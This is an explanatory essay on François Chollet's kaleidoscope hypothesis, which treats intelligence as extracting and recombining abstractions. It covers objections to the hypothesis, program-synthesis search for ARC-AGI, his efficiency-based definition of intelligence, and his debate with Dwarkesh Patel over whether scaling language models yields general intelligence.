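# François Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis about abstraction and intelligence

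## What the hypothesis says and where Chollet has stated it

The kaleidoscope hypothesis is François Chollet's conjecture about the world and what it takes to understand it. Chollet is the AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks for machines. He compares experience to a kaleidoscope, whose mirrors turn a few glass beads into seemingly endless patterns. Every day looks new, but he thinks a small number of basic patterns, which he calls atoms of meaning, recur throughout our experience in different combinations.

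He usually follows this picture with a theory of intelligence and then a verdict on current AI. His first claim is that a small set of atoms is enough to describe everything we meet. His second is that intelligence means efficiently extracting those atoms from experience and efficiently recombining them in new situations. Once extracted, an atom becomes an abstraction, which is a reusable pattern, representation or program that leaves out irrelevant details. His third claim is that base LLMs, which answer directly without working on the problem first, extract abstractions but do not recombine them.

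A person could accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, someone who agrees with the theory of intelligence might still think the stock of patterns is enormous. It is also possible to accept the claims about both the world and intelligence, but expect a large enough network to learn recombination by itself. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on roughly this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

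A large language model (LLM) is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a huge body of text. The developers then freeze the parameters before people use the model. Chollet objects to the parameters staying fixed during use. In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares the frozen model to a static database, good only for retrieval. Newer systems also reason, search or even train further while they work on a problem, and he judges those differently.

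Generalization means handling cases that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs can sort new photographs of them, which Chollet calls local generalization. He reserves "extreme generalization" for people's ability to handle situations unlike any they have met, with little or no new data. The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more contested. In his 2024 keynote (Metacast has a machine-made transcript), Chollet prefers to define it as the ability to handle problems nobody prepared the system for, rather than the ability to do most economically valuable tasks. On his website he goes further and equates "general intelligence" with algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction.

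He built ARC-AGI to test for that ability. *On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced it as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In the original format, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which one unstated rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The test-taker must infer the rule and produce the output for a new input grid, using only core knowledge, meaning the basic notions of objects, number, geometry and agents that humans have at birth or acquire in early childhood. Like a kaleidoscope, each task combines familiar elements in an arrangement that the test-taker should not have seen before.

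### How the wording changed

The idea seems to have grown out of a view about analogy. Manning's *Francois Chollet* page dates the second edition of Chollet's textbook to October 2021. The closing chapter of that edition, *Conclusions*, has a section headed "Intelligence as sensitivity to abstract analogies". The chapter already has separate headings for two kinds of abstraction, one for perception and one for reasoning, but none for the kaleidoscope.

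The idea had its name by 2023 at the latest. In *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, a set of slides for a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, Chollet (2023) labels it "Hypothesis" and writes that the complexity of any domain results from "the repetition, composition, transformation, instantiation of a small number of 'kernels of structure'". This is his most careful wording. It lists four operations on these kernels, where later versions mostly have only "recombination". It also covers any domain, which allows chess and cookery to have different kernels.

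Chollet gave the keynote in August 2024 at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this version he described the universe, with kernels of information in place of the beads. The phrase "atoms of meaning" appears to have come a little later, in a clip from a forthcoming interview. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk used that clip to open its film of the keynote, released that October, according to the episode notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (2024). The full interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), followed on November 6. Chollet returned to the hypothesis on June 16, 2025, in a talk at an event for startup founders in San Francisco, later released as Y Combinator Startup Podcast's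 *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI* (2025). According to getAbstract's summary, he traced the world's apparent novelty to a small set of reusable abstractions.

Chollet's fullest written statement of the hypothesis is the *Future of AI* chapter in the third edition of the textbook (September 2025). The hypothesis now has its own heading there, and he sums it up as "a few seeds, endless variation".

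Chollet's definition of intelligence has changed in substance as well as wording. In 2023 and 2024 he defined it as sensitivity to analogies, and told the Seattle audience that there was little more to it than that. By 2025 he had split it into two processes, acquiring abstractions and recombining them on the fly, and in *Deep Learning with Python* he calls recombination arguably "the most important half". The split matters because the case against base LLMs rests almost entirely on recombination.

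Chollet also became more critical of language models. In the 2023 slides, he wrote that whether LLMs can abstract is "not a binary question" and placed them partway up a scale from isolated facts to the invention of new models. In the keynote, he allowed that their low but non-zero ARC scores might reflect some intelligence, if memorization did not explain them. In the 2025 chapter, he wrote that base LLMs have "zero ability" to recombine what they know when they meet a new problem. This claim was stronger but limited to base LLMs, since by then there were reasoning systems to contrast them with.

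### What is new in the claim about the world

Much of this is familiar from philosophy of mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is compositional. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they explained this by supposing that thoughts have reusable parts and a syntax for arranging them. They also doubted that the neural networks of their day could produce compositional thought without merely implementing a symbol system, so Chollet's complaint about language models has a precedent. But their thesis was about the form of thought. It could be true even in a world of endless unrelated novelty, though compositionality would be of little use there.

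The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has long placed analogy at the core of thinking, is closer to Chollet's early wording. His former student Melanie Mitchell reviews this tradition in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where analogy means perceiving essential similarities between situations. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she gives the example of someone who hears a story and replies that the same thing happened to them. The two events are not literally the same, but the listener can map one onto the other. Such a mapping links one case directly to another and doesn't require a set of basic parts. Chollet adds the claim that such a set exists and that it is small because of how the world is.

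### The argument from precedent

His main argument for this, in Deep Learning with Python, starts from the premise that an intelligent agent can draw only on its past experience and whatever knowledge it was born with. If a situation had nothing in common with either, no amount of intelligence would help. Yet people constantly cope with new situations, so those situations must have something in common with what came before.

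Chollet gives examples of people making sense of new things by comparing them to familiar ones. Someone from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might call it a large, loud metal bird that does not flap its wings. People called the first cars horseless carriages. Shoppers find the milk in a supermarket they have not visited before by thinking of other supermarkets.

The argument seems right but limited. It covers the situations people manage to handle, and gives little evidence about those they can't. It also shows only that new situations overlap with old ones, which is much weaker than showing that everything could be built from a small stock of atoms. Similarly, every resident of a village could be a cousin of some other resident even if the village had many residents.

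To close the gap Chollet appeals to nature. The analogies are not only in our heads, he writes, because physical reality is full of isomorphisms, that is, cases where two things share a structure. He lists three: electromagnetism is analogous to gravity, animals resemble one another because of shared origins, and silica crystals are similar to ice crystals. Each holds up, for a different reason. The force between two charges and the force between two masses both fall off with the square of the distance, so the equations have the same form:

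F = k·q₁q₂/r² and F = G·m₁m₂/r²

The likeness between charge and mass is limited, since charge comes in two signs and mass in one, which is why charges can repel. Animals are alike because they share ancestors. Each oxygen atom in ice, and each silicon atom in common forms of silica, sits at the center of a tetrahedron of neighbors, and this similar geometry produces similar crystals. So nature reuses structure for several unrelated reasons, but we can't infer from these examples how many structures there are.

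### Objections

The hypothesis gives no criterion for an "atom" and no number for "few", which the textbook describes only as "relatively small". The atom that electromagnetism and gravity share could be the inverse-square law, the idea of a force that weakens with distance, or multiplication. All three are reusable, and nothing in the hypothesis determines which one is the atom, yet the count depends on that choice. A physicist can describe all ordinary matter with a handful of particle types, which makes the claim true but doesn't help a shopper find milk. At the level of shops, birds and carriages, there might be tens of thousands of atoms, about as many as the words an adult knows.

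The best reply is to fix a language and then count. Among the early ARC successes in Chollet's slides is a program by J. S. Wind that had 142 hand-written grid operations and tried combinations of up to four. Four-step chains alone number 142⁴, or about 407 million, and the program solved 20.6% of the test tasks. There, "few atoms, many patterns" has a plain meaning. One can extend the idea beyond grids by asking about compression. Write L(x) for the length of the shortest description of an experience x. A library of parts earns its place if

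L(library) + Σ L(xᵢ given the library) < Σ L(xᵢ)

that is, if stating the parts once and then describing each experience in terms of them takes less space than describing every experience from scratch. "Few" would then mean that the library grows slowly as experiences pile up. This is a claim that evidence could refute, and it suits Chollet, who points to the mathematics of description length as a way to measure generalization. But somebody would have to do the counting, and the answer would still depend somewhat on the language they began with.

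In 1972, long before the hypothesis existed, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more awkward objection, that anything resembles anything else in some respect. If a universe contains three things, a, b and c, and every class of things counts as a property, then a and b share exactly two classes, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and so does any other pair. With n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair is equally alike. Goodman could therefore agree with Chollet that everything is similar to everything else, and add that we learn nothing about the world from this.

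Chollet cites people seeing elephants, ships and fish in clouds as an example of analogy. This makes the problem worse, because seeing an elephant in a cloud does not help anyone predict what the cloud will do next.

Chollet can answer that a likeness counts only if it supports successful prediction or action. The metal bird partly passes this test. A 17th-century observer could infer from it that the thing flies and will come down somewhere, but would be misled about what it eats. Goodman's trick is also harder to use where the likeness is an exact match of structure, as with the two force laws, because the match either holds or fails once someone has specified the parts and relations. I think this reply works, but it requires replacing "Everything is similar to everything else" with the claim that *useful* likenesses recur widely. Picking out the useful ones is then a large part of what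 intelligence does.

Learning needs some regularity, because if every pattern of outcomes were equally likely, a learner could do no better than chance on cases it had not seen. But it may not need atoms, since smoothness is often regularity enough. Chollet writes in his textbook, in a passage reprinted in Dejan's *Why deep learning works*, that generalization in deep learning has "much to do with the structure of the information in the real world". His example is handwritten digits, stored as 28 × 28 arrays of integers. With 256 possible shades per cell, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such arrays, and almost none look like digits. Those that do lie close together, so that one 4 shades gradually into another, and a network can learn to recognize them by interpolating between examples, without first finding a small stock of parts.

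The natural answer is that smoothness only helps with cases close to the examples. The jet is not a slight variation on any bird, so someone who sees one for the first time needs pieces that still work in cases very different from those where they were found. That is a fair argument that the pieces are reused, but not that there are few of them.

Having few atoms is also not enough to make intelligence useful. Stephen Wolfram studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change color step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a table of eight entries determines every step. Wolfram at first assumed that such simple rules must leave some deep regularity in the output. On Wolfram Science, he reports gradually concluding that most of these systems have no hidden regularity beyond obvious cases like repetition and nesting. An observer could still work out the eight entries,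 the equivalent of the kaleidoscope's beads, from a few rows, but knowing them gives no shortcut to the millionth row. For intelligence to be useful, the recombinations must also be shallow enough that the parts remain recognizable and usable, and at the scale of supermarkets and carriages they often seem to be.

The size of the stock does affect how hard it is to recombine the patterns. A computer can easily search all four-step chains of 142 operations, but 100,000 operations would give 10²⁰ chains. A mind with that many patterns would need a good sense of which ones to try.

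## How abstractions are extracted and recombined, on Chollet's account

In his 2023 slides, Chollet uses five pieces of Python code about addition, arranged from least to most abstract, to explain how a mind acquires the patterns it later chooses among.

Chollet starts with isolated facts, such as one function that returns 4 for two plus two and another that returns 5 for two plus three. He then replaces them with a lookup table, a single function that takes x and finds 2 + x in a list of cases. He counts even this as abstraction because one function covers many values of x. But each entry is independent of the others. Chollet deliberately includes a wrong one, 7 for 2 + 3, and the correct entries around it don't fix it.

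The third piece is an exact algorithm for adding any x and y. It works on the numbers in binary and repeats two operations. The first adds each column and ignores the carries. The second collects the carries and shifts them one place to the left. The function then treats these two results as its new x and y, and stops when there are no carries left. For 5 + 3 it runs like this:

| Step | Sum without carries | Shifted carries |
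|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 (binary 101) | 3 (binary 11) |
| 1 | 6 (110) | 2 (10) |
| 2 | 4 (100) | 4 (100) |
| 3 | 0 (0) | 8 (1000) |
| 4 | 8 (1000) | 0 (0) |

The function returns 8 for 5 + 3, though it contains no entry for that sum. It correctly adds every pair of non-negative whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added. Chollet calls the range of situations an abstraction can handle its operational area, and even this function's area is limited. Given −1 and 1, it keeps producing carries until Python halts it with an error.

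The fourth and fifth pieces produce abstractions, while the first three only produce sums. The fourth is a procedure that takes examples and returns a function like the one above. Chollet writes only question marks in its body. The fifth does the same from very few examples, and he labels it the "holy grail".

Learning from few examples is hard because many rules fit them. "2 and 2 give 4" fits addition, multiplication and raising to a power. "2 and 3 give 5" eliminates the last two, but not the rule "add the numbers unless one of them is over a million". A learner therefore needs some prior preference among the rules that fit.

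### Two ways of finding what things share

In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet describes two ways of extracting an abstraction, which differ in how they compare things. Value-centric abstraction groups things by how close they are on a continuous scale. His example is someone who finds beetles of several species in the backyard, groups the similar ones and forms a typical specimen, or prototype, for each group. If three beetles in a group are 8, 9 and 13 millimeters long, the prototype has their average length, 10 millimeters, which matches none of them. The person then compares each new beetle with a handful of prototypes and uses the nearest one to predict whether the beetle will bite.

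Program-centric abstraction means finding structure that two things share exactly. Suppose one program finds the largest shape in a picture and crops the picture around it, while another finds the largest shape and paints it red. Both contain the same sequence of steps: group touching cells into shapes, count the cells in each, and keep the shape with the most. A programmer can turn that sequence into a function that any later program can use, even if the two original programs have little else in common. Chollet says two instances can be enough for this, while prototypes need a lot of experience to become reliable.

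Chollet links value-centric abstraction to perception and intuition, and program-centric abstraction to reasoning and planning. He thinks almost everything people do mixes the two. For example, a mathematician writes a proof in discrete steps but has a vague sense beforehand of where it is going.

Chollet also concedes that the two kinds of abstraction form a spectrum. A continuous curve with enough coefficients can pass through any set of discrete points, and a digital computer handles continuous quantities with discrete programs. So the difference is largely in how much data and effort each needs for a given task. He says a neural network can learn to sort five numbers, but it needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. For recognizing handwritten digits, by contrast, he expects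 thousands of lines of hand-written rules to reach perhaps 90% accuracy and a trained network to do better with much less effort.

### Recombination as a search for programs

On-the-fly recombination means combining stored abstractions into a model made for the problem at hand. Chollet's preferred way to do this is program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples of inputs and outputs. An invented task in the style of ARC-AGI shows what the search has to find. Each number stands for a color, and 0 is the background:

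```
input        keep largest   recolor      mirror
0 0 0 0 3    0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0    1 0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 2
1 1 0 0 0    1 1 0 0 0      2 2 0 0 0    0 0 0 2 2
```

The test-taker sees only the first and last grids and has to work out the steps between them. A program that reproduces every example pair is a candidate for the unstated rule.

Searching for the right chain of operations is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added step. J. S. Wind's program, which won the 2020 competition, uses 142 operations. A computer that tested a million chains per second would finish the 2.9 million three-step chains in three seconds and the 407 million four-step chains in seven minutes, but the five-step chains would take 16 hours and the six-step chains 95 days.

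Chains are also the easy case, because in most programs a step can use any earlier result. If every operation took two inputs, each either the original grid or an earlier result, the kth step would have 142 × k² options. There would then be about 234 billion four-step programs. Some would be duplicates (in the task above, mirroring before recoloring gives the same grid), but the number would still be very large without them. Chollet says this is why program synthesis can so far produce only very short programs.

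His remedy has two parts. The first is to have a neural network guide the search, much as experience suggests to a programmer a few approaches to try. If the network narrowed each step to ten likely operations, there would be only 10,000 four-step chains to test. The shortlists have to be good, though, because even if each has a 90% chance of including the right operation, all four will do so only about 66% of the time. Chollet thinks useful programs may lie close together in a way that lets a network learn where to look. In his 2023 slides, he mentions an early experiment in which using a language model to guide a search over Python programs doubled performance on ARC.

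The second part is to store useful pieces. After solving many problems, the system looks for parts that its solutions share, turns them into functions and puts them in a library for later tasks. Suppose it stores "keep the largest shape and recolor it" as a single operation. The invented task then needs two steps instead of three, and the search covers 143², or 20,449, chains instead of 2.9 million. But every function added to the library makes all later searches wider. With a thousand stored functions, there would be 1.3 million two-step chains, nearly half the original 2.9 million. If a few abstractions really do recur everywhere, as the hypothesis claims, the library can stay small and still be useful.

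There is some independent evidence that guided search works. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program searcher that has no neural network and is guided by hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version of the benchmark, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with the previous year's leading neural system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either system alone. These results support Chollet's preference for combining intuition with search, although people supplied this searcher's intuition by hand.

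In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) find that language models are inefficient and unreliable at program synthesis that needs a large search. They therefore have coding agents turn a small set of the models' reasoning traces into symbolic solvers. The compute-intensive reasoning happens once, and the resulting code can be reused, much like an entry in Chollet's library.

### Ndea

Chollet set out his plan with Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024). They also founded a company, Ndea, to pursue it. Y Combinator's *Ndea* page lists a team of 15 and traces the name to the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). In its founding statement, Ndea compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. The founders wrote that other leading labs were also exploring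 program synthesis, but that most considered it a small part of what AGI needs, whereas Ndea gave it equal weight with deep learning.

In an interview that Y Combinator released in March 2026, Chollet described a more radical plan, in which the shortest symbolic model that explains the data would replace the neural network's adjustable curve altogether. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters during training, can't search for such a model, so Ndea is working on a substitute called symbolic descent. Chollet put the chance of success at around 10 to 15%.

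Ndea has published little that outsiders could use to judge this. The paper list on Chollet's website includes nothing from the company. One relevant paper, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), has an Ndea co-author, Clément Bonnet. It starts from the problem that people usually have to write a searcher's operations by hand, and these may not suit a new domain. According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, the system develops its own discrete language during training, along with a neural network that executes programs in that language one symbol at a time. For a new task, it produces an initial program and then improves it by gradient descent.

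The system learns its own atoms instead of receiving 142 from a programmer, so it is directly relevant to the question of where atoms come from. But it relies on the procedure that symbolic descent is meant to replace, so it is better evidence for the original mixture than for the newer plan.

Céline Hocquette, now on Ndea's technical staff, and Andrew Cropper present a related idea in a 2024 paper featured on Ndea's podcast Abstract Synthesis. They break each example into many small facts about how input relates to output, so the system can learn short reusable rules instead of one long program. This fits the podcast's February 2026 recap, in which Ndea described the challenge as making the right parts of the search space searchable, rather than searching faster.

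Researchers outside Chollet's circle also combine symbolic search with gradient-based training, and *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys this research area.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's emphasis on few examples goes back to his 2019 paper. There Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. In simplified form:

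intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the courses of training that the system might receive.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

- **Priors** are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
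- **Experience** is the relevant new information available to the system at each training step, added up. If a fast learner needs 10 steps of a course and a slow learner needs 100, the slow one's total includes all 100.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

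Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 times its skill. The second needs 0.7 because it has to see the same material repeatedly, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75 times its skill. A system whose makers had built in the solution would score close to zero, because it would have almost nothing left to generalize.

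The formula counts information but not computation, so an exhaustive search through 407 million chains could score well if it needed only a few examples. In 2019 Chollet treated efficiency in computing, time and energy as optional extras. By 2025 he had written in his textbook that anyone who has to enumerate every possible chess move is not very intelligent. That change makes the computation needed for recombination part of his definition of intelligence, but the formula has no term for it.

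Ndea's search for the shortest model is also in tension with the 2019 paper, which warns that the simplest program consistent with past data may generalize badly. Chollet's example has three points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A learner that has seen only the first two might choose the short rule "x is greater than 0", which gets the third wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearest one gets it right. The two positions favor different programs on a single task, but perhaps they are compatible if Ndea wants the shortest description of experience across many tasks, where a longer but more general method would make the whole description shorter.

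### Criticism of the definition

The logician Yuri Gurevich objects to Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty because it divides one shortest-program length by another, and these lengths depend on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this dependence because switching languages changes a length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can greatly change a ratio. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Gurevich gives the example of a task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one language. In another language, where every description is a million units longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is close to the maximum of 1.

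Gurevich grants that one could fix a language in advance. But the lengths are also uncomputable, and no computable function stays within a fixed distance of them. The objection succeeds against using the formula for measurement, but it weakens the underlying idea less, and Gurevich accepts that the mathematics can serve as inspiration. Chollet presented the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true account of intelligence.

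Chollet admits that fully quantifying priors would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. He also excludes people's inborn assumptions about how to learn from the count, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. One of these assumptions is that information in the universe has a modular and hierarchical structure, which is close to the kaleidoscope hypothesis. But he concedes that the line between knowing something and knowing how to learn is subjective, and a system's score changes depending on where we place borderline abilities, such as finding our way around in two dimensions.

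Other critics question whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model with frozen parameters and deterministic output that always answers correctly in some domain. The model can't learn, but under the paper's definition it is intelligent in that domain, and learning efficiency is a separate dimension. Chollet would call the frozen model a skill program, the product of intelligence. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intelligence", but it affects what people should test.

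*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency is human-centered and presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet accepts that it is human-centered and defends this because human tasks are the only range we know how to assess. The second objection seems to misread the formula, which adds up experience however unevenly the learning goes. But one system may learn quickly at first and then slow down, while another does the opposite, so which counts as more intelligent can depend on the level of skill required. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, raised the more basic question of which real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. ARC-AGI is Chollet's practical answer, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

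### Does thought need discrete programs?

Chollet's account also assumes that human reasoning works with something like programs. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this view because nothing in a neural network's architecture guarantees that it will combine ideas systematically. This is true, but a system can acquire an ability that its architecture does not guarantee. Blackmore, Feng and colleagues (2025) use guided program synthesis to model how people break a visual scene into parts and recombine them. Such a model can show that programs are one way to produce the behavior, but not that the brain uses them.

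Arithmetic gives evidence both for and against the idea that people run exact programs. They make carrying mistakes in long sums, which would be odd if they did. Yet they can also state the rule, use it to find the mistake, and apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper.

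## The argument that larger language models will not become generally intelligent

Chollet accepts that larger models know more and can do more. His complaint is that scaling improves the wrong thing. He means pretraining scaling, which is training a model with more parameters, data and computation before anyone uses it. His argument, put together from Deep Learning with Python and his interviews, has four premises and a conclusion:

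1. The future always contains situations that nobody prepared for.
2. Handling such a situation takes on-the-fly recombination of stored abstractions.
3. A base LLM is a fixed curve fitted to past data. It can retrieve stored programs and interpolate between them, but it can't build new ones.
4. Scaling gives the model more stored programs but does not give it recombination.
5. So scaling raises a model's skill and not its intelligence.

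The claim about the future shows why the conclusion matters, but the conclusion would follow without it. Chollet says that in a world that never changed, a large enough memory could handle everything and nobody would need intelligence.

In June 2024, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel challenged every step of this argument for about an hour in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said later in the episode that he had been playing devil's advocate. Chollet and Mike Knoop were there to launch the ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. Neither Patel nor Chollet mentions a kaleidoscope, but Chollet relies throughout on the idea of a stock of reusable building blocks.

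### How new is the future?

Patel began by asking why it should matter that a situation is new to a person if the model has already seen it, since LLMs see almost everything during training. Chollet answered that nobody can train a model on everything, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. Even a model trained on millions of tasks has seen zero percent of the possible tasks. He said insects get by on behavior that evolution encoded in their genes, but human lives are too unpredictable for that.

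The point about infinity is weaker than it sounds, because Chollet's own addition function handles infinitely many sums that nobody has ever tried. A model's success in new situations depends on whether they follow rules it already has. The kaleidoscope hypothesis makes this more likely, since new situations would then consist of old pieces. To support his argument, Chollet needs changes that require a new arrangement of the pieces, not just new values in an old arrangement.

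Patel asked when a boss would notice that a newly hired programmer was really an LLM. Chollet answered that it would probably be on the first day, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. But he conceded that memory alone can automate almost any job whose demands stay fixed, and that this could include many jobs. His argument is therefore compatible with very large economic effects, and he could still say that a model was not intelligent even if it replaced every remote worker.

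### Retrieving a program or building one

Patel then turned to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which he said the leading models scored 95%. One problem asks how many students in a class of 30 are some other age if one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought solving this took reasoning. Chollet said that depends on what one means by reasoning. A model might recognize a familiar type of problem, put the new numbers into a stored template and run it. Or it might have no template and have to build one from pieces of others, which he considers far harder. He thinks LLMs only do the first.

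Patel mentioned that the company Scale AI had written new questions in the style of GSM8K, and that the leading models did as well on these as on the originals. This is good evidence that those models had not memorized the answers, though they may still have memorized the templates.

Patel also objected to the word "memorization". He argued that we say a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, so we shouldn't call the same skill memorization in a model. Chollet agreed that people often do exactly what LLMs do. Someone who learns to add at school memorizes a procedure and reapplies it, and he thinks most schooling is like this. He thinks people differ from LLMs because they can also cope when they have no procedure to apply.

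That answer is consistent but hard to test. Nobody has a list of the templates in an LLM, so Chollet can explain almost any success by supposing that the right one was there. Patel gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after it was given a dictionary and grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data, which surely included plenty of translation. But the words and grammar of this language came from the prompt, so the model had to combine them with what it already knew, which seems to be at least a modest form of recombination.

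Chollet's other, better reply was that if LLMs could pick up new tasks this way, they should do well on ARC, where each task is much simpler than a language. Patel suggested that they might just have trouble reading grids as strings of numbers. Chollet said this could not be the main problem, because an LLM trained on some ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them.

Chollet's comparison of a frozen model to a static database proves less than he thinks, because a fixed program can still do new things with new inputs. A Python interpreter does not change when it runs code that nobody has run before, and J. S. Wind's search program for ARC stays the same from one task to the next. So frozen parameters don't rule out recombination. A narrower limit is that a base LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, so it can chain together only a limited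 number of steps before it must output something.

### What Chollet concedes

Patel asked Chollet why larger models can learn a new pattern from fewer examples, and Chollet said they have more reusable building blocks to draw on. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but his 2019 formula divides by everything the system brought to the task, including its earlier experience. Needing fewer new examples therefore doesn't necessarily make a larger model more intelligent by his definition, since it may need fewer only because it has already learned from so many old ones.

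Patel's next example was grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get unseen cases right. Chollet explained it as compression. He said the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalize best, and continued training can push a network toward shorter programs. He agreed that this produces real generalization, and that LLMs, which have limited room, store reusable pieces of programs and, where possible, build each new program from pieces they already have.

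This is close to Chollet's own account of how a mind builds a library of abstractions, so Patel asked why the process should stop. If compression leads a model from single cases to a skill, and then to something that many skills share, a larger model might eventually reach fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems one has not been prepared for. Chollet replied that the model is still a curve, and that a curve allows only local generalization. He did not explain how to tell in advance how far local generalization extends.

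Patel made a similar argument about creativity, proposing that scientists mostly juxtapose existing ideas and that this might be interpolation in a space with more dimensions. Chollet allowed that interpolation can be creative but denied that it could deal with every kind of novelty, because otherwise LLMs would already be AGI. That doesn't answer Patel, who was asking about larger models than those that existed. Chollet said "I think so" when Patel suggested that LLMs cover the early part of a spectrum of generalization.

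### Which part is hard?

By this point Chollet and Patel were closer to agreement than they had seemed at first. Patel said his friends who believed in scaling thought models would also need deliberate reasoning, perhaps trained by using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. They expected this to be fairly easy to add to a large pretrained model, and to happen within a couple of years. Chollet thought instead that scaling up the memory was the easy part, because it only took more data, and that the reasoning architecture was "the very hard and unobvious part".

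Jack Cole's ARC entry, which they discussed, supports both sides of the argument. It had scored about 35% with a language model of only 240 million parameters. The model trained further on the examples in each test task before answering, and Chollet said that without this step it would get 1 or 2%. So nearly all of the score depended on adaptation, as he would expect. But the adaptation was just more training of a pretrained model, which is the kind of simple addition that Patel's friends had in mind. Chollet described it as shallow recombination of millions of building blocks, the opposite of programs that search deeply through combinations of 100 to 200 operations. He also noted that Cole's model had first trained on millions of generated ARC-like tasks, whereas a five-year-old needs no such training.

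Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he would ask how, because training on enough similar puzzles would amount to memorizing the test. Patel asked whether an 80% score would put us on track for AGI. Chollet said "quite possibly, yes", but he wanted to see it from a model that had not been trained to anticipate the test. He said that whether reasoning would be easy to add was an empirical question.

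### Ciphers

Chollet's evidence that LLMs only retrieve comes largely from simple tasks they used to fail. According to Metacast's transcript of his 2024 keynote in Seattle, he presented a hypothesis based on these failures that an LLM's performance depends entirely on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is.

One of his examples is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He told Patel that LLMs could decode common shifts like three and five but would fail at a shift of nine. Someone who knows the general method can use any shift, so he concluded that the models had memorized particular cases.

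In the keynote he used 13 as his example of an unusual shift, which was a poor choice. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that internet forums widely use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and that shifts of one and three are common in tutorials. Ciphers are still a good test because the most common shifts are not simply the smallest, so researchers can separate the effect of familiarity from that of the number of steps.

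Chollet's general point had support at the time. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It got 82% of ordinary English texts right at a shift of three, but only 34% at a shift of nine. With nonsense words, it got 16% right at a shift of three, although the method is the same whatever the words are.

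But other details suggest that GPT-4o knew more than particular cases. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a Python function for the task, the function worked for every shift and every kind of text. So GPT-4o could write the general algorithm but not reliably carry it out. It also did much better at decoding, where it wrote out each letter substitution, than at encoding, where it just gave an answer. At a shift of nine, it correctly decoded 68% of the ordinary texts but encoded none correctly.

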